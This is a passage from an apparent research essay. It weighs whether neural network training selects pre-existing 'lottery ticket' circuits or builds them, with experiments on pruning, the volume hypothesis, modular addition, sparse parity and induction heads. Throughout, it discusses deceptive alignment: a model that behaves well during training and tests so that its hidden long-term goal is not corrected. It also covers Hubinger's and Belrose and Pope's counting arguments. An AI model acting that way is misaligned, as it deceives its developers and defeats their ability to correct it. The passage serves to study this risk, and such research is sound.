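Width alone doesn't make a practical network linear. Vyas and colleagues found exponents of 0.276 and 0.279 for networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer, both well above the infinite-width value. With the number of examples fixed at 4,000, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then lowered it, bringing the network closer to the infinitely wide one. The theory applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller.

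The scale of the weights matters too. *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* describes Greg Yang's work on a different infinite-width limit, in which neurons do learn new features. His networks outperformed the NTK, though he could compute the limit only for networks with very few layers or with linear neurons. Wentworth's observation that weights move less as networks grow therefore depends on how the networks are scaled up.

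Even an ordinary network is close to linear at the start of training. In one of Vyas and colleagues' experiments, the network and its linear version behaved almost identically for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, and then diverged. The approximation becomes useful again late in training, once the network has learned its features. Some fine-tuning of pretrained models is close to linear for a similar reason.

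In the comments on Arike's survey, one reader doubted that the linear picture applies to the latest language models, because architectures had changed. Another replied that the doubt didn't depend on new architectures, since the approximation already does substantially worse than ordinary fully connected networks. The experiments on image classifiers support the second commenter's point and give little reason to expect language models trained from random weights to be more linear. The first commenter added that Wentworth's criticism of the pruning results stands either way.

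## Random sampling of networks and the claim that deceptive solutions outnumber aligned ones

The danger from a malign ticket depends on how likely training is to pick it. Kokotajlo addressed this in a comment on Flint's summary of Demski's post. He started from Wentworth's claim that SGD in effect picks at random among the tickets that fit the data. If so, a deceptive ticket that scores perfectly is as likely to be picked as any other ticket that does. Kokotajlo expected deceptive agents that score well to outnumber aligned ones, so he expected deception.

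The claim that deceptive solutions outnumber aligned ones is a counting argument. If N_D deceptive tickets and N_A aligned ones fit the data, and we ignore tickets that are neither, the probability of deception is N_D / (N_D + N_A). This formula is only correct if every ticket has the same chance of being selected, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

### Hubinger's two kinds of training

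Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, made a fuller case. He assumes that training is demanding enough that a model can only do well if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model would then score equally well:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
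- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and behaves well so that training won't change it.

These solutions score equally well, so the outcome depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others. Hubinger considers two possibilities. If path dependence is high, runs on the same data can end in very different models, depending on what each run learns along the way. If it is low, similar runs end in essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on.

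Hubinger found some evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes performed very differently on new tasks after fine-tuning on identical data. But networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a very long time and then converge on the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, though he thought real training could fall in between.

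Hubinger's argument for the case of high path dependence concerns the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, the model learns proxies for the intended goal, such as heading for the right edge of the screen in a game where the coin is always there. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. To become internally aligned, it would need perfect proxies before it understood its training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because each further improvement to a proxy adds less to performance. A corrigibly aligned model needs an accurate pointer to whatever defines the developers' wishes, and it loses performance whenever the pointer is slightly off.

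He argues that deception takes a smaller change, in which SGD turns the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model with the long-term goal of collecting coins that also understands its training has a reason to do exactly what training rewards for now. In this argument training constructs the deception, so it would work even if the random network contained nothing resembling a deceptive circuit. It depends on whether the change to the weights is in fact small, which is an empirical question.

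The low path dependence case is the one that resembles ticket selection, because only the candidates and their weighting matter. Hubinger starts by counting essentially one way for a model to have exactly the developers' goal, several ways to point to it, and a huge number of long-term goals that would give the model a reason to pretend to be aligned.

He then gives a version based on simplicity, essentially the argument that Kirk found persuasive. He assumes that every model consists of a world model, a search procedure and a goal, and that the first two are about the same in all three kinds. A deceptive model's goal can stay simple however complex the training goal becomes, so simplicity should eventually favour deception. Speed favours the aligned models, since a deceptive one has to work out each time that it should behave well.

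Low path dependence still differs from Demski's picture in that the initialization hardly matters. His tickets belong to a particular initialization, so another set of random weights might hold different ones.

### How often SGD finds each function

Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence includes the work by Mingard and colleagues that Wentworth relied on. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* summarizes their claim that training selects a function with probability proportional to its volume, which is the share of possible weight settings that compute it.

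*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training the same network a million times, each time from new random weights. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell even digits from odd ones in 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped once the network got all the training images right, and the researchers then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same 100 answers, so there were 2^100 possible functions, about 1.3 × 10^30.

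For comparison, they needed to know how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each function. Write P(f) for the probability that random weights compute the function f, and P(S) for the probability that they fit the training set S. By Bayes' rule, any f that fits S has probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

P(S) is the same for every function, so the relative chances of the functions that fit are fixed before training. Random networks almost never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues couldn't find ones that did by sampling networks directly. Instead, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only in the limit of infinite width.

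The two methods agreed closely. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the outcomes, they were the same functions for both methods, and the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The agreement was much worse when the researchers randomized a fifth of the training labels (and used 50 test images instead of 100):

| Training labels | Average test error after training | Average test error with random weights | Share of training outcomes that random weights also produced |
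|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% |
| 20% randomized | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

With noisy labels, training still found nearly all the functions with a large volume, but it also found many with a small volume. Noisy labels make the differences in volume smaller, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that volume predicts the outcome only when these differences are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

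Training settings matter too. With a different loss and the Adam optimizer, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the researchers used 512 images per batch instead of 32. They regard such differences as second-order effects, which is fair if the aim is to explain why networks generalize at all, but the differences might matter more to a developer worried about a rare kind of failure.

The linear approximation matched SGD less closely than random weights did. Linear training of an infinitely wide network found functions that accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's outcomes. So the evidence for random selection doesn't support Wentworth's view that SGD selects from the tangent space in particular.

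The study also does not show that the functions were in any one network before training. Each of the million runs began with new weights, so the study measured how often SGD reaches a function across many initializations. SGD could build every function from scratch and still produce these frequencies if functions with a large volume are easier to reach from most starting points.

Mingard and colleagues make this plausible with an analogy from biology. Evolution tends to arrive at RNA structures roughly in proportion to how often random genetic sequences produce them, because a search is more likely to find common structures first. Evolution is the standard example of a process that builds things, so a match with random sampling is compatible with training either building circuits or selecting ones that are already there.

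### Guessing the weights

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) sampled real networks instead of using an infinite-width formula. Its method, Guess and Check, draws random weights until a network gets every training example right. The paper also proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize because good solutions occupy much more of the weight space than bad ones.

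Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 for LeNet, a small image classifier with somewhat over 10,000 weights. The networks had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. The randomly drawn networks that fit the training images did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, even though such a network can fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong.

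That comparison covers only networks whose losses were similar after the researchers rescaled their weights. Chiang and colleagues noted that SGD does much better without this restriction, because guessing mostly finds networks with a higher loss. The selection argument is about which networks each method produces overall, so the unrestricted comparison seems more relevant to it.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found another problem. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they produced 2,000 networks by SGD and 2,000 by guessing weights. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, the same range used for guessing, its networks averaged 83.6% on new images and the guessed ones 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same. The large starting weights had produced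 large outputs, which made the gradients tiny once the network classified every training image correctly, so SGD nearly stopped at that point.

Peleg and Hein conclude that the solutions SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the training data. Running SGD from networks found by random guessing nearly always improved them. Wider networks did better with SGD but no better with guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra layers generally hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or made little difference to it, which suggests that the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

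These results contradict the idea that SGD simply samples by volume, at least with very little data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile them with the evidence on the other side. It estimates how much of the weight space of networks with binary weights gives each combination of training and test accuracy. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues had likewise found that SGD and random weights matched more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

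### What small tasks can show

These experiments are small because guessing takes so many attempts. A network that labelled two classes at random would get all 16 images right once in 65,536 attempts, and all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem with their formula, but they still need small test sets because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples they need.

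Small experiments can refute general claims, such as that networks need SGD to generalize. They can also show how closely SGD matches random sampling as network width or the amount of data changes. We can't use them to estimate the odds of deception in a large language model, because a classifier of zeros and sevens has no long-term goals and no understanding of its training. Text also often has more than one reasonable next word, so training on it may be closer to the noisy-label experiment, where volume was a poor predictor.

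Theory can cover larger networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) describes the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks, and studies it in matrix factorization, a simpler problem that theorists often use as a stand-in for neural networks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result for ReLU networks of any width and depth. It cites work by Mingard and others, up to 2025, that treats SGD as a kind of random sampling, and asks how well purely random weights would do.

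Madhow and Wang proved a bound on the error of a network whose weights are chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. If the network is W neurons wide and D layers deep, and a smaller network w neurons wide and d layers deep could also give the right answers, then the large network's error rate on new inputs is very probably at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

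A rough calculation shows why:

1. The large network can compute the small one's function if w neurons in each layer do the work and the rest don't interfere. This fixes about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total, and leaves the others free.
2. If a random weight is close enough to its required value with probability 1/q, random weights compute this function with probability of at least about q^(−wWD).
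3. A network with error rate ε gets n random training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn).
4. Bad networks therefore take up less volume than good ones once εn is larger than wWD · ln q.

For W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, the function fixes about 100,000 of the network's 10 million weights. (The factor d in the theorem comes from q, because a deeper small network may need more precise weights.)

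However, the theorem does not protect against deception. It bounds errors on new inputs from the same source as the training data, and a deceptive model answers those correctly. A small deceptive network would have the same kind of guaranteed volume as a small aligned one.

The calculation suggests that a solution's size matters far more than the number of possible goals. If the deceptive solution needs one more neuron per layer than the aligned one, it fixes roughly another WD = 10,000 weights. With q = 10, that reduces its volume by a factor of 10^10,000, which no plausible number of alternative goals would offset. If the aligned solution needs the extra neurons instead, as Hubinger's simplicity argument implies, the deceptive solution has the advantage. These volumes are lower bounds, so the example only illustrates how sensitive the outcome could be to size.

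### The overfitting analogy

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that counting arguments provide no evidence of deception, because the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. A network trained to sort images into ten classes could label 1,000 test images in 10^1000 ways, only one of which is entirely correct. Even if we allow up to 50 mistakes, only about one labelling in 10^867 is good enough. If training chose at random among the functions that fit the training data, with each labelling of the test images equally likely, the network would get about 100 of the 1,000 images right, but real networks often do far better.

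In the digit experiment, more than half of the 2^100 possible answer sheets have between 47 and 53 mistakes, yet the trained networks averaged fewer than two. Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of functions that fit the data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so counting the functions of each kind is a very poor way to predict which kind training will produce.

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to treat all the functions that programs compute as equally likely. In his view, a proper counting argument instead treats each bit of a program as equally likely to be 0 or 1. This gives the same weighting as Solomonoff induction, which favours simple functions.

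This version doesn't predict overfitting. Memorizing the labels of 50,000 training images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. Suppose a general rule for recognizing the images takes 100,000 bits. Programs that memorize the training labels can answer the test images in 10^1000 ways, but their combined probability is only about 2^(−166,000), because each one has to store those labels. The general rule has a probability of 2^(−100,000), which is about 2^66,000 times as high.

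Hubinger's counting argument can still work even if the simplest aligned goal is simpler than the simplest deceptive one. If, to use made-up numbers, the aligned goal takes 100 bits and each deceptive goal takes 110, each deceptive goal is 1/1,024 as likely as the aligned one. Deception is still more likely overall if there are more than 1,024 such deceptive goals. Hubinger therefore needs to estimate both how many goals there are and how complex they are.

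Belrose and Pope's side answered that a measure that gives short programs exponentially more weight contains substantive assumptions, so Hubinger shouldn't call it indifference. Hubinger said that the weighting follows from treating each bit as equally likely and requiring programs to halt. His critics also saw no reason to think that arguments about such programs carry over to neural networks. If they did, the critics might accept that the result was malign, but they took this as a sign that the measure is a bad model of deep learning. They preferred to rely on research into the biases of actual network architectures.

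Hubinger conceded that the formalism isn't strong evidence for deceptive alignment. He valued it for preventing mistakes in reasoning, as a proof checker does, even if the assumptions are wrong. Another participant objected that it mostly restated informal intuitions in symbols, such as the idea that a network divides cleanly into a world model, a search procedure and a goal.

Belrose and Pope seem right about Kokotajlo's version, which gives an equal chance to every ticket that fits the training data. But their analogy doesn't show that deception is unlikely. A deceptive model would label all 1,000 test images correctly, so it isn't among the many bad labellings that real training avoids. Networks' strong tendency to generalize shows that training enormously favours some functions over others, but not whether it favours aligned models over deceptive ones.

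### The probabilities that matter

Write D for all the deceptive functions that fit the training data S, and A for all the aligned ones. If training sampled by volume, Bayes' rule would give

P(D | S) / P(A | S) = P(D) / P(A).

P(S) cancels, so the odds depend only on the ratio between how often random weights produce a deceptive function and how often they produce an aligned one. Kokotajlo's argument replaces this ratio with N_D / N_A, and Hubinger's with a comparison of program lengths. Nobody has measured the ratio itself for any model that could be deceptive. Even the true ratio might give the wrong odds, because SGD departs from sampling by volume in some of the experiments above.

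Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the chance of drawing a given trained network at random. Researchers could in principle compare this chance for a model they had deliberately made deceptive and an honest model with the same training score. But that comparison would leave out all the other deceptive and honest solutions in the weight space, and the odds of drawing a deceptive network rather than an honest one depend on the total probability of each kind.

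A more direct approach would be to repeat the real training process many times and count how many of the resulting models are deceptive. If 1,000 independent runs produced none, we could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.3%. But nobody can afford 1,000 runs of a frontier language model, and smaller models may not be capable of deception at all. Researchers would also need a way to recognize a deceptive model without relying on its behaviour in tests, because a deceptive model that understands its situation could behave well in them.

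## Measurements of neurons and circuits during training

The most direct way to test whether training selects existing circuits is to follow the parts of a network from initialization to the end of training. If subnetworks that approximate the final policy are there from the start, as the LessWrong topic page claims, researchers who know what the finished circuit looks like should be able to find an early version of it among the random weights. The studies that come closest to this use small networks and simple tasks, where it is clear what a finished circuit is.

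### Sudden gains from a circuit with two parts

Networks sometimes make no visible progress on a task for a long time and then improve quickly. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda (2022) calls this a phase change and suggests that lottery tickets explain most of it. His main example is the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of AI models, reports that the circuit forms abruptly, just as the model gets much better at using earlier text.

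It's puzzling that this circuit forms at all. Neither of its two parts lowers the loss without the other, so a network with neither part should get no gradient towards either.

Nanda considered three explanations for how both parts of an induction circuit develop. The weights might wander at random until both parts happen to be half-formed, but he thought this unlikely because only a tiny share of possible weight settings produce such circuits. One part might be useful alone and develop first, as a light-sensitive membrane may have done before eyes had lenses. To rule this out as the full explanation, he trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on strings of random numbers in which one stretch repeats. Knowing the previous number doesn't help by itself in these strings, yet the network learned to predict the repeats, though he hadn't checked that it used the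 standard induction circuit. He preferred the third explanation, that a random network contains weak versions of both parts, each of which makes the other slightly useful.

A small example shows why this would produce a sudden gain. Let a and b be the strengths of the two parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − ab)², so the circuit works perfectly when ab = 1. Gradient descent raises a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If both start at exactly zero, neither changes. If both start at 0.01, their product takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If both start at 0.001, the first stage takes 5.8 units and the second still takes 2.2.

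The example also shows that this explanation works for almost any nonzero starting values, which a random network has automatically. A "ticket" of strength 0.01 is a weak tendency that training has to amplify a hundredfold, which is very different from a subnetwork that approximates the final policy.

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Arike points out that Nanda's explanation of phase changes needs the lottery ticket conjecture, not just the hypothesis. Arike adds that even if tickets would explain phase changes, this can't count as evidence for the conjecture, since other explanations are possible.

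Nanda agreed with a commenter that the evidence was fairly weak. He said it is hard to tell a winning ticket at initialization from one that SGD happens to reach in the first 200 steps. His favourite evidence came from Eric Michaud, who studied a network trained on modular addition. After training, the network's representations of the numbers form a circle when plotted along two axes. Michaud plotted the untrained representations along the same axes, and they already looked roughly circular.

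### Neurons in a race

In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) explains what could make a neuron's starting weights lucky and how gradient descent would favour them. The analysis covers networks that sort inputs into two classes using one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. We can picture a neuron's incoming weights as an arrow whose direction determines which inputs activate the neuron and whose length determines how strongly.

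Early in training, each neuron has a target direction, which is the sum of the training inputs from one class that activate it minus the sum of those from the other class. Pinson identifies three principles that govern what happens next.

The first is alignment. A neuron that points far from its target rotates quickly and hardly grows, and neurons that start with similar directions turn towards the same target. The second is unlocking, in which a neuron starts to grow once it points close enough to its target. Its growth follows the equation

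da/dt = λ · g · cos(δ) · a.

Here a is the product of the lengths of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, δ is the angle between the neuron and its target, λ is the learning rate, and g is the strength of the error signal from the inputs that activate the neuron. Before the loss drops, g is roughly constant, so a grows exponentially, and it grows faster for neurons with smaller δ.

The third principle is racing. The neurons that grow first correct most of the errors, which lowers g for the whole group. The slower neurons then stop growing while still small, and researchers can prune them after training.

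Suppose two weights start equal, keep their directions fixed and grow exponentially at rates of 0.9 and 0.6. Their ratio is e^(0.3t), so the first is about 4.5 times as large as the second at time 5 and 20 times as large at time 10. Suppose also that the errors vanish, and growth stops, when the first weight reaches 1. If both weights start at 0.01, this happens at about time 5, when the second weight is 0.22. If they start at 0.0001, it happens at about time 10, when the second weight is 0.05. Smaller starting weights therefore lead to a larger final ratio, because the weights grow for longer.

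Pinson tested the theory on greyscale CIFAR10 images with 1,024 pixels each. A network with 250 hidden neurons learned to separate aeroplanes and cats from cars and birds. With 200 training images and very small starting weights, a neuron's angle to its target at step 0 predicted its final size "to a large degree". The angle at step 500, just before the loss fell, predicted very well which neurons would end up largest. Pinson shows these relationships in scatter plots and gives no correlation coefficient, so it's hard to say how much better the second prediction was. Many neurons also ended up nearly parallel, and merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

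The race was less clear under more ordinary conditions. With starting weights of a conventional size, the plateau before the loss drop disappeared and the exponential growth was harder to see. The growth was even harder to see with 2,000 images, and Pinson expects such a network to be more difficult to prune. The early angles still predicted the final sizes in both cases.

Pinson gives two reasons why nobody can fully predict the winners early in training. Groups of neurons learn at different speeds, so pruning too early may remove a group that hasn't started to grow. And once the loss falls, the target directions can change, which may let a neuron that started badly catch up.

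This is probably the best support for the lottery ticket conjecture so far, because it describes how gradient descent strengthens well-initialized neurons at the expense of others. It would also explain why Zhou and colleagues found that the signs of the starting weights matter more than their sizes, since changing the signs changes a neuron's direction. But the experiments are small, and Pinson didn't retrain the winning neurons alone to check whether they were winning tickets in Frankle and Carbin's sense. It's also unclear how far the result extends to deep networks. Movva and colleagues found that copies of ResNet-20 with identical starting weights produced masks that hardly overlapped, which suggests that starting weights matter less there.

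The winning neurons start with only a slight advantage in direction. A list of 1,024 random weights typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any fixed direction, which is an angle of about 88 degrees. The winning neurons therefore probably start nearly at right angles to their targets, only slightly closer than the other neurons, and they detect something quite different after they rotate. The training data also determine the targets, so a neuron that starts in a favourable direction for one task may start in an unfavourable one for another.

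### Which frequencies survive in modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11. A network can do this by placing the numbers around a circle and working with their angles. The circle of frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/59. Frequency 1 keeps the numbers in order, while frequency 2 goes round twice, so the numbers from the second lap fall between those from the first. There are 29 different circles, and a trained network uses only a few.

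Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, investigated which ones survive. Their network starts by representing each number as a list of 128 random values, which training can adjust. These random lists contain a trace of every frequency. To measure it, write Eₙ for the list that represents the number n and compute

Fₖ = Σₙ e^(−2πikn/59) Eₙ.

The signal of frequency k is the squared length of Fₖ. All 29 signals start at similar levels. By the end of training, three to five are strong and the rest have faded almost to zero.

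To test whether the starting signal mattered, Ding and colleagues drew ten random sets of starting lists and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other layers' starting weights and the training data. A frequency's starting signal had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. When they made one frequency's signal much stronger than the others before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This shows that the starting signal is a cause of survival, which few other studies of tickets have tested so cleanly.

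Frequencies whose signals shrank least during the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used both the starting signal and this early change sorted survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, guessing that none will is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups first.

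They also removed frequencies from the starting lists to see what the network would do without them:

| Frequencies left at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| All 29 | Usually three to five survived |
| The strongest one from an earlier trained network | The network revived others and ended with four |
| The two strongest from an earlier trained network | The network solved the task with these two, and sooner than with all 29 |
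| One or two chosen at random | The network struggled and ended with at least three |

The third result looks like a winning ticket, since two well-chosen frequencies work better than two random ones. But as in the original lottery ticket experiment, the researchers had to train a network first to learn which ones to keep. The second and fourth results favour the view that training builds circuits. The network brought back frequencies whose signals the researchers had set to zero, so a circle can develop from no signal.

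In one sense, a random network already contains all 29 circles. Ding and colleagues point out that when a network represents each number with more random values than there are numbers, some pair of weighted sums of those values places the numbers on a perfect circle. Finding the two sums means solving 118 equations with 256 unknowns. But other sums can arrange the numbers in any pattern, including useless ones, so the circle comes from the choice of sums, much as a supermask comes from the choice of mask. The same problem weakens Michaud's evidence, because he took his axes from the trained network.

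Ding and colleagues also measured how closely each frequency's starting pattern resembled a circle, and found no clear evidence that frequencies with better circles were more likely to survive. If training selected circuits that already worked, we would expect those frequencies to have an advantage. The result suggests that a frequency with a strong starting pattern can survive even if the pattern is poorly shaped, and that training then forms the circle.

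The competition between frequencies depends on the training settings. Ding and colleagues used strong weight decay, which removes frequencies that the network does not need. Without weight decay, all the frequencies remained and the network failed to generalize.

The experiment matters for Demski's argument because the loss depends little on which frequencies a network uses, so small differences at initialization help determine which ones survive. An honest and a deceptive circuit that score equally well might compete in a similar way. However, the surviving frequencies all help compute the same sums. The experiment shows how initialization can affect which implementation of a function a network learns, but it involved no malign function that training could have selected.

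### Slow progress on a task with no partial credit

In the task computer scientists call sparse parity, a few of the switches on a long panel control a light, and the goal is to find them from examples. Flipping any relevant switch turns the light on or off, and the other switches do nothing. The task is hard because a guess that misses even one relevant switch predicts the light no better than a coin toss. If three of 50 switches matter, there are 19,600 possible triples.

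In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task. Their main tests used up to 30 switches, of which up to four were relevant. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then quickly fell to zero. Judged by the error alone, training looks like a blind search that eventually succeeds by luck.

Several findings contradict that explanation. Some blind searches succeed almost immediately, but in a million training runs Barak and colleagues saw none that finished much sooner than usual. When they repeated training from the same initial weights with different examples, the runs took similar amounts of time. Training time therefore depended strongly on the initial weights and little on the particular examples.

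Barak and colleagues note that a random network's chance of having any substantial correlation with the right answer shrinks exponentially with the number of switches, so an initialization is unlikely to contain even a rough solution when there are many switches. But the network's gradient at the start is slightly different for the relevant switches.

For example, suppose a neuron's inputs are five switches, each coded as 1 or −1, and the right answer is x₁x₂, so only the first two switches matter. If the neuron gives all five switches the same positive weight, it is active when at least three of them are 1. If the network's output also starts near zero, the first gradient step changes the weight on switch i in proportion to the average of x₁x₂ · xᵢ over all inputs, with cases where the neuron is inactive counted as zero. This average is 3/16 for each relevant switch and −1/16 for each of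 the others, so the step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three.

Before this step, the neuron treated all five switches alike. The gradient carried information from the training examples about which switches matter, and repeated steps can gradually build that information into the weights. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of gradient a Fourier gap, and prove that in a simplified network, SGD steadily amplifies this gap during the long plateau.

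They also trained networks with a single neuron that responds in a wave pattern, and these learned the task too. The starting weights still affect how quickly such a network learns, but it's hard to describe its training as the selection of a winning ticket, because one neuron doesn't provide many subnetworks to select from.

Nanda found similar hidden progress in a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The network showed grokking, meaning it memorized its training examples first and learned to answer new ones much later. At different stages of training, he disabled part of the algorithm that the finished network uses and measured how much worse the network did on the training examples. The damage increased smoothly well before the network could answer new examples. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) developed this into a general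 method for finding gradual changes that underlie sudden ones. These measurements are good evidence against a random walk, but they don't favour Nanda's ticket explanation over construction, because a circuit that SGD built from nothing useful would also develop gradually.

### More neurons as more chances

Luck matters more when training examples are scarce. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different widths on fixed sets of sparse parity examples, with 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples.

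Edelman and colleagues explain this by treating width as a parallel search. With few examples, noise in the gradient can hide the signal that distinguishes the relevant switches. How many examples a neuron needs depends on its random starting weights, so a wider network is more likely to include a neuron that needs few. They call these neurons lottery tickets.

They make this precise for networks in which each neuron starts out connected to only s of the n switches, where s is smaller than the number k of relevant ones. The chance that all s connections go to relevant switches is roughly (k/n)^s, so a network needs about (n/k)^s neurons to include one this lucky. Its theorem then requires about (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. For 60 switches of which six matter, and leaving out constants, this gives:

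| Connections per neuron at the start | Neurons needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 |

Each additional lucky connection cuts the data requirement by a factor of ten and raises the width requirement by the same factor. The lucky neuron doesn't compute the answer before training. In the last row it is connected to three of the six relevant switches, and training has to find the other three. It is a ticket in Frankle and Carbin's original sense because it starts out easier to train than its neighbours.

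But it is not a ticket in Wentworth's tangent space sense. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that methods with fixed features, including the linear approximation of a very wide network, need on the order of n^k examples for this task. Networks that change their features can do much better. Training therefore involves both selection and construction here, because a lucky start determines which neuron learns first and gradient descent builds the feature in it.

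The effect may extend beyond artificial puzzles. Edelman and colleagues also tried wide, sparsely connected networks on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, on which neural networks often do worse than simpler methods. Width and sparse connections both helped, and some of the networks outperformed random forests, a strong method for such data.

### How induction heads form

Of this work, studies of induction heads come closest to language models. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tried to separate the processes that produce induction heads. They held some of the network's internal signals at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learned. If the circuit forms much sooner when a certain signal is already in place, for example, the need to learn that signal probably delayed the circuit in normal training.

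With this method, Singh and colleagues identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the induction head and the sudden drop in loss. They also used these circuits to explain how the training data affect the timing of the drop. This result fits Nanda's idea that each part of a circuit increases the gradient on the others, and the method lets researchers test that idea by fixing one part and watching what happens to the rest.

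Sudden formation doesn't settle where a circuit's components came from, because a circuit could form suddenly once its last component was in place whether the components began as weak random ones or SGD had to create them. Researchers could test this by weakening or removing a candidate component in the randomly initialized network, as Ding and colleagues did with frequencies, and seeing whether the same head still becomes an induction head. If another head takes over at about the same time, the component gave the original head an advantage, but the circuit didn't depend on it.

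### From simple features to a deceptive planner

These experiments support a modest kind of selection, in which small differences in the starting weights can influence which neuron comes to detect a feature, which frequency a network uses, or how long training takes. A deceptive circuit would need a very different kind of head start, because deception requires planning towards a long-term goal and understanding the training process.

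Edelman and colleagues' calculation illustrates how quickly the odds fall when several parts must be right together. If each connection has a one in ten chance of being right, a network needs about 1,000 neurons to get three particular connections right in the same neuron. For 12 connections, it would need about a trillion. A planner presumably needs far more than 12. There may be many ways to wire a planner, which would improve the odds, but to offset the decline, the number of ways would have to grow about as fast as the odds of getting any one of them shrink.

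SGD doesn't need such luck because it can build a circuit in stages. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) describes large models as initially unorganized and gaining structure as they train. It cites studies in which small language models first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later more complex patterns such as induction and nested brackets. If deceptive planning develops in a similar order, training includes the early, non-deceptive period that basin arguments rely on.

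Pinson's race also suggests a problem with step 4 of Demski's argument, the claim that nothing in training disfavors the malign ticket. Suppose a neuron grows under the malign regime T′ because it helps produce the malign answers on the extra examples. Those examples partly determine its target direction and growth rate. When the developers train on T, which lacks those examples, the neuron loses that advantage and may lose the race to neurons that help with T. A ticket that would win under T′ can therefore be present under T but never develop.

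This reply doesn't cover a malign circuit that is also useful on T. For example, two general-purpose planners with different goals might both help with the training task. If an early difference made one develop slightly faster, it could correct most of the errors and leave little gradient for the other. The initialization would then affect whether the model ended up deceptive, even though neither planner was present at initialization. The modular addition experiments make this possibility worth taking seriously, but nobody has shown that goals compete this way during training.

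A misaligned solution could also win without any help from the initialization. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a theory of Bayesian learning in which a simple, less accurate solution can beat a complex, accurate one when data are limited. With n training examples, the theory prefers the solution with the lower value of

nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ here measures its complexity. Suppose a misaligned solution has a loss that is higher by 0.01 and a complexity that is lower by 10. It stays ahead until n reaches about 9,100, after which the aligned solution takes over. If the two have equal losses, as in Demski's argument, the simpler one stays ahead however much data there is. SGD may not follow this theory closely, and the simpler solution could just as well be the aligned one. But the comparison depends on the data and on the solutions themselves, so finding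 no deceptive circuit in the random weights wouldn't rule out a deceptive model at the end of training.

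## Fine-tuning of pretrained language models

In pretraining, a network with random weights learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue training from the resulting weights with far less data, for example to turn the model into an assistant or to improve its mathematics. The initialization for fine-tuning is therefore a trained network. If an induction head formed in pretraining, it already works when fine-tuning begins, without any pruning. So fine-tuning could select circuits that are already there, even if pretraining mostly builds new ones.

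### Random changes to pretrained weights

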